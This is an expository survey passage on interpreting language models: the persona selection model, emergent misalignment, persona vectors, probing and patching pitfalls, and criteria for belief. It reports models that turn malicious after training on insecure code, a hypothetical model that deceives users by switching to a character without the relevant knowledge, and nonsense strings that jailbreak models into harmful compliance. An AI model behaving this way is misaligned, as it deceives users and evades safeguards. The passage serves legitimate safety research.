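If Gemini says that it is Qwen, the belief that it is Qwen could belong to the trained network, to the copy handling the conversation, or to a character that the copy is playing. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) identifies inconsistent behaviour as a key objection to attributing mental states to the network or to a single copy. A character might behave more consistently than either.

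*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) develops this idea into a theory of AI assistants. The theory starts with pre-training, in which a network learns to predict a huge amount of text. To continue a story in which Linda asks David for a reference, unaware that he wants the same job, the network has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. It therefore learns to simulate many personas, which are characters with traits, beliefs and goals. Post-training, the further training that turns the network into a product, mostly refines one of these personas, called the Assistant.

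We can write the theory as a rule for updating probabilities. Let $P(c)$ be the network's initial probability that the Assistant is a character of type $c$. If training rewards the response $y$ to the prompt $x$, the new probability is

$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, c)\,P(c)$$

Training a network on a response makes the characters who would have given that response more likely, and others less likely. Several possible characters remain after training, so the text of a conversation can still change which one the network simulates. To predict an AI assistant's behaviour, we ask what the Assistant character would do.

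Describing a language model by its beliefs, goals and character is very coarse, since it replaces billions of weights with the traits of one character, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues ask whether the system's behaviour would ever surprise someone who fully understood the Assistant. This is close to asking whether the description is what Rosas and colleagues call informationally closed. Marks and colleagues don't think the description explains everything an AI assistant does, or that the network simulates the Assistant perfectly.

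### Predictions about training

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained language models to insert security flaws into code without telling the user. Some of the models then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world when asked about unrelated things. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to the persona selection model, training on such code makes a malicious Assistant more probable because someone who slips flaws into other people's code is more likely to be malicious.

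One objection is that most insecure code comes from careless programmers rather than malicious ones. Suppose careless programmers are 200 times as common, but leave a flaw in 30 per cent of their programs, compared with 90 per cent for malicious ones. One flawed program triples the odds of malice, but carelessness is still more likely by about 67 to 1. Ten flawed programs multiply the odds by 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, which makes malice more likely by about 295 to 1. The code in the experiment always contained a flaw, so malice could be the better explanation even though it is rare.

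However, a programmer so careless that every program has a flaw would explain the examples even better. The prediction depends on which characters the network learned from its pre-training text and how common they were, and nobody can yet list these. If the models had remained harmless, a supporter of the theory could have said they had become careless characters, so emergent misalignment fits the theory but was not a risky prediction.

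Inoculation prompting provides better evidence. Researchers train a model on the same insecure code, but with user prompts that explicitly ask for it, and the model does not become broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which doesn't teach the child to bully people. In the formula, a helpful character and a malicious one would now both write the flawed code, so the example no longer favours the malicious one. The difference would be hard to explain if the network only learned to produce harmful outputs, because the training outputs are the same in both cases.

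Other experiments change what a network learns about the Assistant without showing it any examples of the behaviour. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." When they told it to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German. Tice and colleagues (2026) added descriptions of AI systems behaving well or badly to the pre-training text, and the finished assistants behaved correspondingly better or worse. The second experiment comes closer to testing the theory's claim about where the Assistant comes from, because it changes the characters available before post-training starts.

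### Evidence from inside the network

The theory also implies that the Assistant should share internal features with the characters in the pre-training text. Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for such features in versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had become misaligned. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into many features, of which only a few are active at once. A feature they called "toxic persona" was more active in the misaligned versions, and steering with it could increase or suppress the misaligned behaviour. The same feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text.

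Chen and colleagues (2025) found similar directions, which they called persona vectors, for traits such as evil, flattery and a tendency to make things up. Adding one of these vectors to the activations produces the trait. Prompts and training can both shift a model along the same vector, which supports the idea that training works somewhat like a prompt, but with a more lasting effect.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, extracted directions for many different characters. In several models, the main axis along which these directions differed was how close each character was to the default Assistant. Marks and colleagues report that helpful, professional human characters are near the Assistant, and that steering a model away from the Assistant makes it respond as if it were not an AI. The axis also exists in networks that have only been pre-trained. Emotional conversations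 can make a model drift along it, away from the Assistant.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) criticises another account of misalignment as a change of character for relying only on measurements along persona vectors, with no intervention. Wang and colleagues did intervene on their feature, and showed that it affects behaviour. But a direction for "toxic" or "evil" represents only a trait, so finding one doesn't show that the network contains a whole character with beliefs and goals that fit together.

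Some findings also suggest that training does more than select a character. According to *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), models trained on harmful data became worse at playing other characters. When they answered questionnaires in a given role, they chose extreme ratings more often and their answers to the same question varied more. In the model Qwen3-235B, the internal differences between characters became concentrated in fewer dimensions, which did not happen after harmless training. If training had only made one character more likely, the others should have remained intact. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) adds that the persona selection model doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be.

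Marks and colleagues also warn that their own evidence may be biased, because features that a network keeps from pre-training may be easier to interpret than those it learns later. If so, current tools would mostly find reused features even if the new ones were important. Researchers have found some features that exist only after post-training. In one study, these made up less than 1 per cent of the total, but that figure could be too low if the tools tend to miss new features.

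### When the character breaks down

When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its reasoning but answered "No". In the next line it said the sum was correct and apologised. People seldom contradict themselves like this about simple arithmetic, so it is hard to see which character the model could have been playing.

Marks and colleagues suggest that the network had to combine two inconsistent facts about the Assistant: that it knows arithmetic, and that it answers "No" to simple yes-or-no questions about sums, perhaps because they look like trick questions. An actor given contradictory stage directions might also perform unconvincingly.

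Nonsense strings are another difficulty. Zou and colleagues (2023) used an automated search to find strings of jumbled words and punctuation that make a model comply with harmful requests. No plausible character would become more willing to help after reading one. Marks and colleagues reply that the string exploits a bug in the network, much as getting an author drunk might change what a character does. The search looks for strings that make the response begin with something like "Sure, here's", and a character who has begun that way will probably continue.

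Marks and colleagues say what would count against the theory, which no behaviour could refute if every failure of it were treated as a bug. Suppose a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C. The author might want the character to be wrong, might not know any better, or might be using the number to send a coded message. Only in the last case is the line not an attempt to portray the character, and only behaviour of that kind would be evidence against the theory.

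It is hard to tell a failed portrayal of a character from behavior that was never a portrayal, so attributing a mistake to a bug requires separate evidence. If a network can't count the letters in "strawberry" whichever character it plays, it is reasonable to attribute the Assistant's mistake to the network's limited abilities. That explanation fails for 3 + 5, because the network got the sum right in its reasoning. Contradictory stage directions might still explain the false "No". If they do, rewording the question so that it no longer looks like a trick should make that answer less common. Similarly, if nonsense strings work by forcing a compliant opening, they should lose most of their effect when a researcher forces the response to begin with a refusal.

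Without such tests, calling these cases bugs protects the theory from counterexamples. The theory may still be the best description available, just as it can be right to say that a network compares shapes even if it confuses a hexagon with an octagon. But habitually answering "No" to yes-or-no questions about arithmetic is a regular pattern, and someone who knows about it can predict the model better than someone who knows only the Assistant's character.

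### Agency outside the character

For AI safety, the main question is whether all the agency in an AI assistant belongs to the character. Marks and colleagues use "agency" to mean, roughly, having preferences about the future, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting to bring about the preferred outcome. At one extreme, the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only as long as this serves them. People often draw this as a shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own.

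Two things suggest that the second picture is nearly right for current models. First, a network that can already simulate people with goals can become a good assistant by adapting that ability, which is probably easier than learning to pursue goals from scratch. Second, models usually show no sign of having a purpose outside a chat. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a data file and continued the file.

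But the Assistant's preferences can appear in text that the Assistant is not writing. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin. If it landed heads, the model would get a harmless probability puzzle; if tails, it would have to help poison a city's water. The model was asked to continue the user's message, and it gave "heads" a probability of 88 per cent and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions of the test, it favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while the same network before post-training was usually close to 50 per cent. The experiment can't show whether the network acquired preferences of its own or the Assistant's traits leaked into the other voices it simulates.

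More post-training could increase the chance of agency outside the character. Networks that start with random weights can learn to play chess and Go at a superhuman level, so training can produce goal-directed behaviour without a character to build on. Marks and colleagues did not find that their theory became less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they are unsure whether this will last.

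Goals outside the character could be simpler than a shoggoth's. Suppose developers train a model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play Alice, who knows what happened and lies about it. Or it might play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. Bob is honest when he says he doesn't know, and Alice is never asked. This would mislead users just as effectively, but a researcher who examined only the two characters' beliefs and intentions would not find a lie, because the deception would come from the mechanism that selects which character answers.

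## What probes and interventions can and cannot show

We can often predict a model's answers from its beliefs or its character without knowing which activations carry those beliefs. To look for the carriers, researchers read activations with probes and change them with interventions. Suppose someone claims that a certain direction in a model's activations carries the information that Paris is in France. This could mean four things, each stronger than the last:

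- The activations contain the information.
- Changing it changes the model's answers.
- The model uses it when nobody is intervening.
- It plays the specific role claimed, such as supplying the country when the model works out which currency to take to Paris.

Researchers often report evidence for one of these claims as if it supported the next.

### Finding the information

To train a probe, a researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the activations $h$ at a chosen place, and labels each input with the property of interest. For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe computes

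$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

and training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is close to 1 for "yes" inputs and close to 0 for "no" inputs. The network's own weights stay fixed. The researcher then tests the probe on new inputs.

A probe's high accuracy may reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the network has computed. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a part-of-speech probe that learns to label "walk" as a verb. The probe can do this using activations that identify the word, even if they contain nothing about its role in the sentence.

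Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. In a control task, the researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trains a second probe to predict these labels. The network cannot have learned them, so the probe has to memorise them itself. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

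$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

On parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

If selectivity is low, we can't tell where the probe's success came from, as Barez and colleagues point out. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored about 94 per cent on real parts of speech and 74 per cent on random ones. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels comes only from the probe. Activations that clearly identify each word also make its random label easy to learn.

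More recent controls test for a specific shortcut that a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would work when patched. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. For one control, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This suggests that the activations contained relevant information beyond their position.

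A network can contain information that it doesn't use. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from human vision. Researchers can read the category of an object from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. Language models can also encode linguistic properties that they don't need for their training task.

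### Changing the information

Researchers use three main kinds of intervention to test whether a part of the network affects its answers: steering, patching (also called interchange intervention), and ablation. Ablation removes the part's contribution, for example by setting it to zero or to its average.

The effect of an ablation depends on how the rest of the network reacts. When researchers ablate attention heads, later components partly compensate, so a small effect can understate what the heads normally do. A large effect can overstate their role if the ablation also disrupts other components. Hu and colleagues compare this with research on zebra finches, where temporarily silencing one brain area disrupts a bird's song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same area. The sudden silencing had also disturbed other circuits.

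If patching a part of the network changes the answer, that part is sufficient to change it on those prompts. But this doesn't show that the part is necessary, because another route through the network might also produce the answer, as Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*.

Steering leaves even more questions unanswered. If adding a direction makes a model refuse more requests, the researcher has found a way to control refusals. But the direction may mix several concepts, or it may play no part in the model's ordinary refusals. Before saying that the model has a variable for refusal, Joshi and colleagues would want evidence that the direction works in new contexts, affects little else, and combines with the model's other computations as such a variable would.

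### A patch that opens a new route

An intervention can succeed completely and still mislead. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, illustrate this with a layer of three numbers and the output

$$g(h) = h_2 + h_3$$

On input A, the layer's activations are $h_A = (2, 0, 1)$ and the output is 1. On input B, they are $h_B = (0, 0, 0)$ and the output is 0. The first number distinguishes the inputs, but the output does not depend on it. Changing the second number could change the output, but it is 0 on both inputs. The third number differs between the inputs, and the network uses that difference to produce the output.

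Now we patch from A into B along the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which lies halfway between the first two axes. The difference between the inputs has length $(2 + 0)/\sqrt{2} = \sqrt{2}$ along $v$, so the patched layer is

$$h'_B = h_B + \sqrt{2}\,v = (1, 1, 0)$$

The output is 1, as on input A, although the third number is still 0. The patch picked up a difference in the first number, which does not affect the output, and wrote part of it into the second, which is normally inactive. Other patches reveal the problem.

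| Patched from A into B | Layer after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | (2, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First number only | (2, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Second number only | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Third number only | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| Direction $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (1, −1, 0) | −1 |

The last two rows suggest that we could also describe the network as having two extra routes, one that raises the output by 1 and one that lowers it by 1, which always cancel in normal runs. The patch changes only one of them. In a network this small, neither set of axes is more natural than the other.

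### The interpretability illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) called this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* and looked for it in GPT-2 small. The model again had to complete a sentence with the right name, such as "Mary" after "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a book to". Earlier research had found that heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to pick the other name.

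Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a single direction carrying the signal in the layer 8 MLP, which earlier research had found to contribute little, and another in the residual stream just after that layer, which the signal has to pass through. They then patched each direction between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names. The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name and, in brackets, how often the answer switched to the wrong name. A reduction above 100 per cent means that the model favours the wrong name on average.

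| Patch | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | −8% (0.0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |
| Learned direction | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |

The MLP's output matrix maps the disconnected part of the MLP direction to zero, so that part does nothing by itself. Yet removing it eliminates most of the patch's effect, as we would expect if the patch worked like the one in the three-number example. For the residual stream, removing the part that the main name-copying heads cannot read made little difference. The researchers also found an effective direction in the MLP after replacing its weights with random ones, which is strong evidence that the search can create a route as well as find an existing one.

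Wu, Geiger and colleagues objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that the search had failed in the MLP. GPT-2 gets 91.6 per cent of these sentences right, and the patches changed at most 4.2 per cent of its answers. But a part can matter even if patching it alone doesn't change the answer. Makelov and colleagues had pointed out that several components often share a signal, and that three patches that each removed half the preference would together reliably change the answer.

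Wu and colleagues also showed that the test can reject a good direction. Makelov and colleagues had used a toy network that turns an input $x$ into $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$. The third number is the obvious carrier of $x$, but if we remove the disconnected part of its direction, the patch keeps only 20 per cent of its effect. A patch along the misleading direction, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, keeps 40 per cent, so the test wrongly ranks that direction higher. If we rescale the remaining parts to length one, both patches keep their full effect and the test can't distinguish them. This is partly because the toy network has a single output, so only one direction is left after the removal. In GPT-2's MLP, up to 768 of 3,072 dimensions remain. The test is more informative there, but it can't serve as a definition of an illusion.

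Wu and colleagues think "illusion" is the wrong word, since this kind of patch reveals a fact about the network's geometry. If the MLP is described as containing two routes that cancel each other out, then it does carry the signal. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible, but their results suggest that almost every MLP between two communicating components would then contain such a pair of routes, which they find implausible.

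The disagreement is partly about the purpose of the experiment. There is no illusion if the goal is to learn what a patch can make the network do. But patching all of the MLP's activations, which slightly strengthened the right answer, gives better evidence of what the MLP normally contributes.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, recommend making this comparison for every learned patch. They prove that the effects of perpendicular parts add up to approximately the effect of the whole. In the three-number example, the third number and the two diagonal directions have effects of 1, 1 and −1, which add up to 1. So a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. The usual training objective for distributed alignment search keeps rewarding larger effects, so it tends to find such parts.

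Tanyel and Ayvaz used movie reviews to learn a direction in the last state before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B. Patching that direction moved the answer about three times as far as replacing the whole review. When they instead trained directions to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. In another sentence, patching a learned direction at one word had 49 per cent of the effect of replacing the whole input, although patching everything at that word had almost no effect. They conclude that when a learned direction has an effect like this, it is not evidence that the network uses that place.

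A direction that has a larger effect than all the activations together isn't necessarily misleading. The learned direction in GPT-2's residual stream also had a larger effect, but the heads in layers 7 and 8 write to it, and it is close to the direction that the later heads read. This independent evidence makes it much more likely that GPT-2 normally uses the learned direction.

### Activations the network never produces

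In the three-number example, the patch sets the second number to 1, although that number is 0 on both inputs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that common interventions often push activations outside their normal range.

Patching can move a network's activations outside their usual region even when each patched value is normal by itself. Suppose the activations never fall outside a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin. If we take the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is outside the circle. Grant and colleagues found similar departures from the usual activations with three methods used on language models: patching along the average difference between two groups, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and distributed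 alignment search.

Some of these departures are harmless because later layers ignore them. Others activate hidden pathways. In one of the paper's small networks, adding the average difference between classes A and B to either of the two examples of B makes the network answer "A", as intended. But for one of them, it does so through a unit that is inactive on every natural example of A.

A patch can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of that network, the same patched example produces "A" when a separate context value is below 0.75 and a third answer, "C", when it is above. Without the patch, a context value below 1 would never produce "C". A researcher who tested only context values below 0.75 would think the patch had no side effects.

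As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues added a penalty to the search to keep patched activations close to natural ones with the same variable values. In a model with seven billion weights, small penalties made the patched activations more natural without reducing accuracy. In small artificial tasks, the resulting alignments also worked better on new kinds of input. But a patched activation can be close to natural ones and still trigger a hidden pathway.

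### Testing for a specific role

Even if a network normally uses some part of its activations, that part may not do what the researcher thinks it does. Hu and colleagues recommend stating which operation the part performs, then working out which later quantities should change after an intervention and which should not.

In one neuroscience experiment, mice had to wait before moving, and activity on both sides of the motor cortex predicted the coming movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. This suggests that either side could hold the plan and restore it in the other. Silencing one side alone would not have shown where the recovery came from.

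*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes a way to test whether an effect depends on the particular variable in the claim. The experiments tested whether a model uses the information that caused its answer when it explains that answer. The prompts included a sentence stating that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In the three main models, this sentence made that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more common, but at most 6.4 per cent of the explanations credited the expert.

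Patching activations from the answering run into the explaining run moved the model's predictions about the explanation by 0.194 on the paper's scale. Activations from a run in which the expert had chosen a different option moved them by 0.189. Almost none of the effect depended on which option the expert chose, so it is weak evidence that the explanation uses the expert's opinion.

A second test used a direction fitted to represent which option the expert had named. In Llama 3.2 3B, this direction recovered the information very accurately, and erasing it had more effect than erasing a random direction with similar statistics. Eftekharizadeh then scrambled the option labels and fitted another direction by the same procedure. If $\Delta$ is the size of an effect, the relevant quantity is

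$$\text{specificity} = \Delta(\text{real direction}) - \Delta(\text{scrambled direction})$$

The scrambled direction reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect. The standard requires this share to be reliably below half, so the result did not meet it.

A fourth model, Llama 3.2 1B, passed one version of the test. But the edit along the real direction was about three times as large as the edit along the scrambled one, which could account for its larger effect. Changing the expert's choice also changed whether the expert agreed with the model's answer, and the explanation might depend on that agreement rather than on the choice itself.

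The failures are weak evidence about whether the models' explanations use the expert's opinion. The largest effect was about 0.28 per cent of the effect of actually changing the expert's choice. The sentence about the expert also stayed in the prompt, so the models could have read it again while explaining their answers.

### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi and colleagues propose sorting claims with a three-level ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The first level covers associations, such as "these activations predict refusal". The second covers the effects of interventions, such as "changing these activations changes how often the model refuses". The third covers counterfactuals about a particular case, such as "the model would have refused this request if this activation had been different". Evidence from one level does not establish a claim on a higher one.

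The third level is easier to reach in a neural network than in medicine, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with a different activation. But Joshi and colleagues also place claims such as "this is *the* circuit for refusal" on the third level, and a single rerun can't rule out other circuits. They therefore ask researchers to say which alternative explanations their evidence leaves open.

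A pilot study compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. The wording of 53.5 per cent of the claims could suggest a higher level than the method supports. Most of these claims were one level too high, often because researchers had described patching results with words such as "performs" or "the circuit".

The study measures wording rather than the reliability of the findings. Joshi and colleagues put "encodes" on the third level, although many researchers use the word to mean only that a probe can read the information. They also ignored hedges such as "may". When they stopped counting claims that overreached only because of conventional wording, the figure fell to 47 per cent. Language models did most of the classification, and when seven models repeated it, they agreed only moderately on the claims' levels.

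Hu and colleagues offer five principles to guide a series of experiments:

1. Treat the choice of what to study, such as a neuron or a circuit, as a hypothesis.
2. Distinguish information that the network contains from information it uses.
3. Distinguish a part that affects behaviour from a part whose role is known.
4. Find out how the parts depend on one another.
5. Look for what stays the same across tasks and networks, then reconsider the original choice.

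They add that every conclusion depends on how researchers made their measurements.

Under all three proposals, being able to read information from a network does not establish that the network uses it, and changing the network's behaviour does not establish a specific mechanism. But the proposals detect different mistakes. "Erasing this direction changes the explanation" is an acceptable claim on Joshi and colleagues' second level, even if erasing a scrambled direction has much the same effect. Eftekharizadeh's test would show that the effect is mostly generic. A direction that passed that test could still be one of several that carry the same information, so Joshi and colleagues' standard would not support calling it "the" carrier. Only Hu and colleagues' principles address whether a direction was the right thing to look for, though they set no pass mark.

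### What a failed intervention refutes

If ablating a part doesn't change the output, the network may still use that part in normal runs, because a backup or later components may compensate for its loss. The result is evidence only against the claim that the network needs the part on the prompts tested. If steering fails, the researcher may have steered at the wrong strength or in the wrong place.

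When an intervention has an effect but fails a control, the failure removes a reason for linking the effect to a particular variable, but the network may still use that variable. Eftekharizadeh classifies such cases as "not established".

A failed intervention is stronger evidence against a hypothesis that made a definite prediction. The swaps between months and sums in Llama counted against the clock-face algorithm because the algorithm predicted a different result. A failure is also more informative when everything at one place was patched, rather than one direction, because it doesn't depend on having found the right direction. If patching that place has no effect, either alone or together with other parts of the same layer, then the difference between the two inputs probably doesn't reach the answer through it. Patching an entire layer at every position must reproduce the other input's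 answer, so if it doesn't, there is a mistake in the experiment.

Suppose we ablate the direction thought to encode that Paris is in France, and the model still answers "France" when asked which country Paris is in. It may have used a backup. Now suppose we instead replace the direction's value with the one for Tokyo. The model answers that Paris is in Japan, but still recommends taking euros on a trip there. This is evidence against the claim that the direction supplies the country for both answers. But the model could still believe that Paris is in France, because it may store Paris's currency separately or get the country from somewhere else.

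## What an internal state must do to count as a belief

Researchers who look for beliefs inside a language model often train a probe to separate true sentences from false ones, then treat its output as what the model believes. Intervening on the internal state the probe detects can show whether the model uses it. But that state could be something other than the model's own belief, such as a record of what the user thinks. So we also need to know what a state must do to count as a belief.

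### Information, representation and belief

Suppose a user writes, "I'm taking the train from Brussels to Paris, so I won't even have to leave Belgium." Let $p$ be the proposition that Paris is in Belgium. The model's activations could involve $p$ in four ways.

A network's activations could encode information about $p$, meaning that someone could use them to work out whether $p$ is true. This is a weak requirement. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, point out that tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife, although snow has no knowledge of animals. Similarly, a probe that has learned some geography can work out facts about Paris from activations that only identify the word "Paris".

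The model could represent $p$, meaning that some state stands for Paris being in Belgium and later layers use it as such. A model might need such a state to write a novel in which Belgium has annexed northern France. It wouldn't have to believe the story, just as a person can imagine being a head chef without believing they are one.

The model could represent that the user believes $p$ and use this to explain why the user expects to stay in Belgium, even if the model also represents $p$ as false.

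Or the model itself could believe $p$. It would then agree with the user, but it would also list Paris among Belgian cities when nobody had suggested it was one.

### Propositions and attitudes

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers should try to describe AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that the Golden Gate Bridge is large. On a common view, it consists of concepts combined in a particular way. An attitude is a stance towards a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true, intending to make it true, supposing it for the sake of argument, or having a credence in it (a degree of belief between 0 and 1).

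To predict what a system will do, we need to know both which proposition it represents and what attitude it takes toward that proposition. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a model, it could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". If it represents that a war has broken out, it might believe this, want it, or be supposing it to think through the consequences.

Chalmers also distinguishes stored attitudes from active ones. A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep. She makes a judgement when she actively concludes that France has won more medals than Australia. In a neural network, stored beliefs would be in the weights and judgements in the activations. Probes usually read activations, so they can miss a stored belief that the prompt hasn't brought into use.

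The distinction between active and stored beliefs also affects whether a model can revise its beliefs. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) discusses the philosopher Grace Helton's argument that a state is a belief only if the believer can revise it in response to strong evidence. A deployed model's weights normally stay fixed, so nothing in them meets this requirement, but its activations change in response to new information. If a user pastes in the news that a museum has moved, the model can give the new address for the rest of that conversation, then give the old one in the next. By Helton's standard, such a model could have active beliefs but no stored ones.

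Many people think that only something with a mind can have beliefs, and they disagree about whether AI systems have minds. Chalmers avoids this dispute by defining generalised attitudes that don't require a mind. Even a thermostat has them, because it represents the room as being at 60 degrees and aims for 70.

### Logging a model's thoughts

Chalmers proposes thought logging as a long-term goal. A thought logger would take in the computational details of an AI system and list its propositional attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might start with the goal of winning. It might then record a judgement, with a credence of 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win, followed by the goal of making that move and the move itself. A fuller log would also record which attitudes led to which others, and which parts of the system implemented them.

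The log could never be complete, because anyone who believes $p$ arguably also believes "$p$ or $q$" for every $q$. Researchers could instead log only the active or most important attitudes, or search the system for attitudes of a particular kind.

Current methods could each supply part of a log. Probes can detect whole propositions, but the standard method requires a separate probe for each proposition, trained on examples where someone knows the truth. It is also unclear how to train a probe for a goal.

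Sparse autoencoders don't require anyone to list the propositions in advance. In a 2024 study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest autoencoder had 34 million features, of which around 100 were active at a time. But the features that researchers could interpret mostly stood for concepts, such as Rwanda or sadness. A list of active concepts doesn't show how they combine into a proposition, or whether the model believes that proposition or wants it to be true. Some features may not stand for concepts at all. One was active when the model was being sycophantic, and a model could flatter people without having a concept of flattery.

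Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is already in sentences and sometimes states goals and probabilities, so it looks most like a thought log. But it can leave out important attitudes and give false reasons for an answer.

A log would also need rules for deciding what a state is about. According to Chalmers, philosophical theories of this mostly rely on two principles, one based on the information the state carries and the other on how the system uses it. Information seems to work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, while use often leaves several interpretations open. Many theories therefore combine the two.

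### Three conditions for representation

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* sets three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property, and gives a test for each. The three conditions include both principles.

The first is information. Let $Z$ be the property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular, and let $h$ be the activations. Their mutual information with $Z$ is

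$$I(Z; h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

where $H(Z)$ and $H(Z \mid h)$ are our uncertainty about the property before and after we see the activations. A probe's average prediction error, measured in bits, can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty. So if half the subjects are singular, which makes $H(Z)$ 1 bit, a probe with an expected error of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits.

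The second condition is that the model uses the information about $Z$. To test this, we remove that information, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the output gets worse in the way we would expect. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If we remove the information about whether the subject is singular, "is" and "are" should become about equally likely. If the model instead gives "was" 99 per cent, we have changed something, but probably not the information about the subject's number.

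This test is hard to carry out perfectly. Nobody knows exactly how later layers read the information, so the edit has to make every plausible probe for $Z$ less certain, and it should barely change the predictions of probes for other properties. In practice, researchers can train only some of these probes.

The third condition is that the activations could misrepresent the property. Harding includes this because we often want to explain a model's mistakes. In one imagined case, BERT wrongly labels the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the researcher changes the activations so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If BERT is then more likely to label the sentence grammatical, this is evidence that it had misrepresented the word.

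Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defends a similar account but warns against tying representation to success. Someone who always aligns a map of Toronto the wrong way round still has a map, even though they will reliably get lost and might do better without it. So a test of use should look for the particular change we would expect if the system uses the representation, which won't always be a drop in performance.

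### Does a belief have to aim at the truth?

A model can represent whether a noun is singular or plural without believing anything about it. Hofweber and colleagues think beliefs differ from other representations in what makes them correct. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, but there is nothing wrong with imagining something false.

They argue that a model trained only to predict text has no beliefs, even if it represents the world accurately. Its internal states fulfill their function if they help it predict the next token, and sometimes a simple but false representation of the world might do this best. Further training that rewards truthful answers can give these states a new function, and then they can become beliefs. Connecting the model to a camera or deliberately choosing true training text might do the same. But human raters can reward only what they think is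 true, so it is unclear whether their feedback gives a model's states the right connection to the truth.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, put less weight on a system's purpose. Evolution favours creatures that reproduce, but humans track the truth in some areas because doing so helps them reproduce. A network trained to predict text might likewise track the truth because that helps it predict.

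A state's purpose also seems less useful than its function for predicting what a model will do. Suppose further training preserves a state because it leads to truthful answers, but leaves the state's causes and effects unchanged. On Hofweber and colleagues' view, the state might become a belief, even though the model would use it exactly as before. Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions concern what a state does, so researchers can test them without determining its purpose.

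### Accuracy

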